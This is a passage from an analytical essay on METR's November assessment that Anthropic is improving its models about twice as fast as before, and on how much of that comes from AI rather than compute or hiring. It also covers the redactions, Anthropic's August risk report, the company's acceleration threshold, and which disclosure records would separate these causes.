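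The episode involved models in training, not coding assistants, but it is relevant to estimating what OpenAI would have achieved without AI agents. Researchers found other uses for the chips within a week, so the estimate should assume that the agents' chips would have gone to other work, such as more experiments. Assuming that those chips would have sat idle would overstate the agents' contribution.

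### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November, goes further than OpenAI's reports because it estimates both the size of an acceleration and AI's share of it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff at the company between 12 August and 29 October. The team conducted about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

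*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR, although METR got more access than it had expected. METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety research before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

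METR recorded the date when each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff. A public release can come months later or not at all, so a chart of public release dates places some models too late and omits others. The internal date is also when a model can start to speed up research on its successors.

### Twice the old rate

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 times or 3 times the old one.

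The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the capability index. Scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). dprkay estimates the new slope on METR's chart at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier slope of about 15.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Modelling choices matter at least as much. METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 when it changed the assumed distribution of task difficulty, and most of the alternative distributions fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would leave hardly any acceleration to attribute.

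With models from all developers included, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two readings that METR gives of this gap:

- Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low. Part of the later rise would then be an illusion, and 1.4 would be closer to the truth.
- Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than other developers do. Other companies' scores would then exaggerate what their models can do, and comparing Anthropic's models only with each other would be more reliable.

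Testing old and new models from several developers on tasks none of the models had seen would help decide between these readings. Anthropic's existing benchmarks are becoming less useful for this because its models now score close to the maximum on many of them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report the same difficulty with METR's evaluations of public models.

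The unreleased models strengthened the case for a lasting change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview could explain the data from public models alone. The later internal models stayed on the steeper line, and adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9. However, Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster by comparison.

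### Why METR credits AI with most of it

Bot Mutiny reports that METR was confident the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Steady growth in compute produces a steady slope on a capability index, so compute could double the slope only by growing much faster. Judging by the Llama models, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 7 points. At that rate, the 14 extra points a year would require training compute to grow about 100-fold a year on top of its usual growth. The conversion is rough, but the required growth is so implausible that the exact rate hardly matters. METR did not need such a conversion, because it saw Anthropic's compute records.

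This finding doesn't cover experiment compute, which Tadepalli thinks Anthropic probably expanded too.

METR's guess was that AI caused a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. That is a share of the increase in pace, so it doesn't mean that AI made progress twice as fast. If the pace rose from 1.0 to 2.0 and AI caused 80% of the rise, the pace without this extra help would have been 1.2, and AI's factor is 2.0/1.2, or about 1.7. The table applies the same calculation to METR's other estimates:

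| Pace relative to 2024–25 | AI's factor if it caused 80% of the rise | AI's factor if it caused half |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

All these factors leave out whatever AI was already contributing between March 2024 and October 2025. They are also too low if progress without AI would have slowed as ideas got harder to find.

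METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. But its main analysis fits a single straight line to the whole period since October 2025, which implies a constant pace. If the pace was constant while AI's contribution grew, the other factors must have faded at about the same rate. A change of method that brought large gains for only a few months could explain this. One candidate is large-scale reasoning training, which nostalgebraist thinks benefited Anthropic a year later than OpenAI. Alternatively, the pace may have changed, with the data too noisy to show it. dprkay's working hypothesis is that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and only recently reached double the old rate.

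In the interviews, one researcher said that implementing a single idea could once take up to two days, so colleagues left some experiments undone, but that they now test many more with AI's help. Another named hiring as probably the biggest cause of the speedup. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, so the 80% refers mostly to AI helping people.

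Anthropic's staff reported the 12x uplift in informal Slack polls in October, voting with emoji. METR treated it as very loose evidence, which seems right, since an uplift of 12 is hard to reconcile with a 1.7x speedup in overall progress unless labour matters little. With two thirds of progress coming from software, a 1.7x overall speedup requires software to improve twice as fast. Using Redwood Research's exponent of 0.55 on labour, that takes an uplift of only 3.5. An uplift of 12 would imply an exponent of about 0.28.

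### What the redactions leave unverifiable

METR could publish its main conclusions but not most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any information that wasn't public, and said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the missing information. A table in the assessment lists what METR could and couldn't discuss.

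Outsiders can check the general shape of the trend, because they can test Anthropic's public models. They can't check the following:

- Scores of unreleased models. The argument that the acceleration has lasted depends heavily on these, and METR didn't measure them itself.
- Estimates of algorithmic progress. With these, outsiders could do the first round of growth accounting and see how much software sped up.
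- The evidence for the 80%. Cotra, who works at METR but neither took part in the project nor saw the full version, notes that METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted.
- The other causes. One Anthropic researcher's preferred explanation appears in the published text only as "[redacted non-AI factor]".
- Bottlenecks. METR found none that would clearly stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic removed the details.

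Even the full evidence might not settle the question. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. The 80% is therefore best treated as the opinion of a well-informed group, and other forecasters should be reluctant to narrow METR's range without new data.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. Anthropic has incentives both to overstate and to understate how much AI speeds up its research. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Investors may like accelerating research, but evidence of it could also bring regulation and stricter obligations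 under Anthropic's own policy.

### The August risk report

Three months earlier, Anthropic had published its own estimate in its August 2026 risk report, which covers February to July. According to Benzinga's summary of the public version, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated R&D as low, but with less confidence than before. One reason, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), was that the models had outgrown Anthropic's best task-based tests.

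METR also read a private version, and Brinsa describes how it differed. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This criticism is fair, because "not yet by a factor of 2" is also consistent with 1.3, and readers had no way to tell that Anthropic's estimate was so close to 2.

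In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early warning is useful only if it comes before the risk is high. METR had already complained, in its review of Anthropic's February report, that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely.

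Anthropic's August figure of "just below 2" and METR's November figure of "about 2" have different baselines. Anthropic's compares research with and without AI, while METR's compares progress in 2026 with progress in 2024–25. Converting METR's estimate to AI's own contribution gave a factor of about 1.7. For that to match Anthropic's figure, AI would have had to make progress in 2024–25 nearly 1.2 times as fast as it would have been without AI.

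That seems high for a period when most coding agents were new and METR's first trial found that AI slowed developers. The August estimate may have been too high, as Anthropic suspected, or AI may cause more than 80% of the acceleration. The two organisations may also have meant different things, since a twofold speedup of research is a smaller claim than a twofold speedup of all progress.

### Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold

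In the documents for its share sale, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already met the threshold, because progress had doubled and AI was probably the main reason.

METR's central figures make the case less clear. The policy requires progress to be twice as fast as the best earlier rate and also twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions. If causes other than AI had raised the pace to 1.2, the second condition requires a pace of 2.4, and METR's estimate was about 2. Observed progress would satisfy that condition only if AI had already been contributing substantially before October 2025, so that the pace without AI was below 1.2. But the policy also counts expected progress, which Anthropic relied on when it announced later in November that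 it had met the threshold. A company whose models kept improving at research could reasonably expect to pass 2.4 soon.

### Other responses

Many forecasters had expected a much smaller effect. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and one well-known forecaster had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz was not surprised, pointing out that six weeks earlier, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had given an estimate of at least 1.5. The earlier predictions aren't clearly wrong, though, because the table above gives a speedup of 1.3 for a pace of 1.4 if AI caused 80% of the rise, or for a pace of 2 if AI caused half.

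Davidson (2026) concludes in *Updates from METR report* that if more AI labour has doubled the pace of progress, experiment compute can't be as strict a limit as some economists have argued, although it could still become one later. This inference depends on labour alone having caused the doubling. If Anthropic also expanded its experiment compute, as Tadepalli argues, the doubling is consistent with a strict limit. Davidson also thinks part of the speedup came from progress having become easier, for example through reinforcement learning, rather than from greater research effort.

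dprkay gives the most detailed sceptical reading of the public data. dprkay redrew the chart with a jump at Mythos Preview and got a later slope 1.63 times the old one, or 1.69 times if the steeper slope starts ten weeks after the jump. Both estimates are lower than 1.9 because the jump accounts for part of the rise. dprkay also wonders how there could be a jump if Mythos Preview's training compute was on trend. One answer is that the Opus models released soon afterwards used less compute than the trend would predict, which would make Mythos Preview look exceptional by comparison.

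dprkay's other doubts are about the index. Benchmark designers respond to new models by writing harder tests, and developers respond to the tests, so the scores might tend to form straight lines whatever the underlying progress looks like. The error bars are also wide enough for the apparent change of slope to be partly noise.

Hiring is a real alternative to AI as a cause of the acceleration, but probably a modest one. dprkay guesses that the number of capabilities researchers grows 1.5-fold to twofold a year. If Anthropic had moved from the lower rate to the higher one, after a year it would have a third more researchers than on its old path. With a labour exponent of 0.55, its software would improve about 1.17 times as fast, and overall progress would be about 1.11 times as fast. That increase is roughly an eighth of the acceleration that METR measured. Hiring a few exceptional people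 could have a larger effect, which headcount wouldn't capture.

### Records that separate AI from compute

Both companies have said they want more disclosure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much of AI R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how compute is allocated. The company also plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access to its internal systems and data. Oversight matters for safety but does little to explain what caused a speedup, so an assessor studying attribution should start with the other two measures and ask for more detail on them.

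The first four rows below come from the metrics that Chan and colleagues propose. The other three address the problems that remained at OpenAI and Anthropic:

| Record | What it shows | Does it tell AI apart from compute? |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher headcount, by team and experience | Whether hiring explains the speedup | No |
| How researchers divide their time | Which work agents have taken over | Partly |
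| Capital's share of R&D spending | Whether research relies more on machines | No |
| Compute by use | Whether experiments got more chips than the old trend would predict | Yes, apart from joint effects |
| Queues for chips, and idle chips | Whether researchers were waiting for chips or chips for researchers | Yes |
| Training compute needed to reach a fixed score | How fast software improved | No |
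| Results of teams with older and newer models, at equal compute | What the newer models add | Yes |

Capital's share of spending is a good sign of automation in general, but it rises whether a company buys chips to run agents or to run experiments. Breaking down compute by use separates the two. The breakdown needs at least four categories: final training runs, experiments, agents that do research work, and models that generate training data. METR had planned to check the split between capabilities and safety research, but that split doesn't separate these uses.

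The training compute needed to reach a fixed score measures software progress, which AI, extra staff and extra experiments could all have caused.

If time records show that researchers spend half as much time on coding while their output of working code rises, extra chips are an unlikely explanation. But the records don't show how useful the saved time was, and researchers may spend it waiting for experiments.

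Comparing teams gives the best evidence but is the hardest to arrange, because few managers would withhold the best model from half their staff. Outages can sometimes substitute for it. If a coding agent is unavailable for two days while the cluster keeps running, the drop in completed experiments measures the agent's short-term contribution at constant compute. The drop when part of the cluster fails but the agents keep working measures the contribution of compute. An assessor should ask for logs of all outages over a year, because a single one could coincide with a holiday or a deadline. Outages of a few days will still miss slower effects, such as researchers choosing different projects once they can rely on agents.

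Companies could release much of this without publishing figures they consider sensitive. For example, Anthropic could state its experiment compute as a multiple of the amount projected from its 2024–25 trend, without giving totals or describing the experiments. A multiple close to 1 would largely answer Tadepalli's objection, while a multiple of 2.5 would support it.
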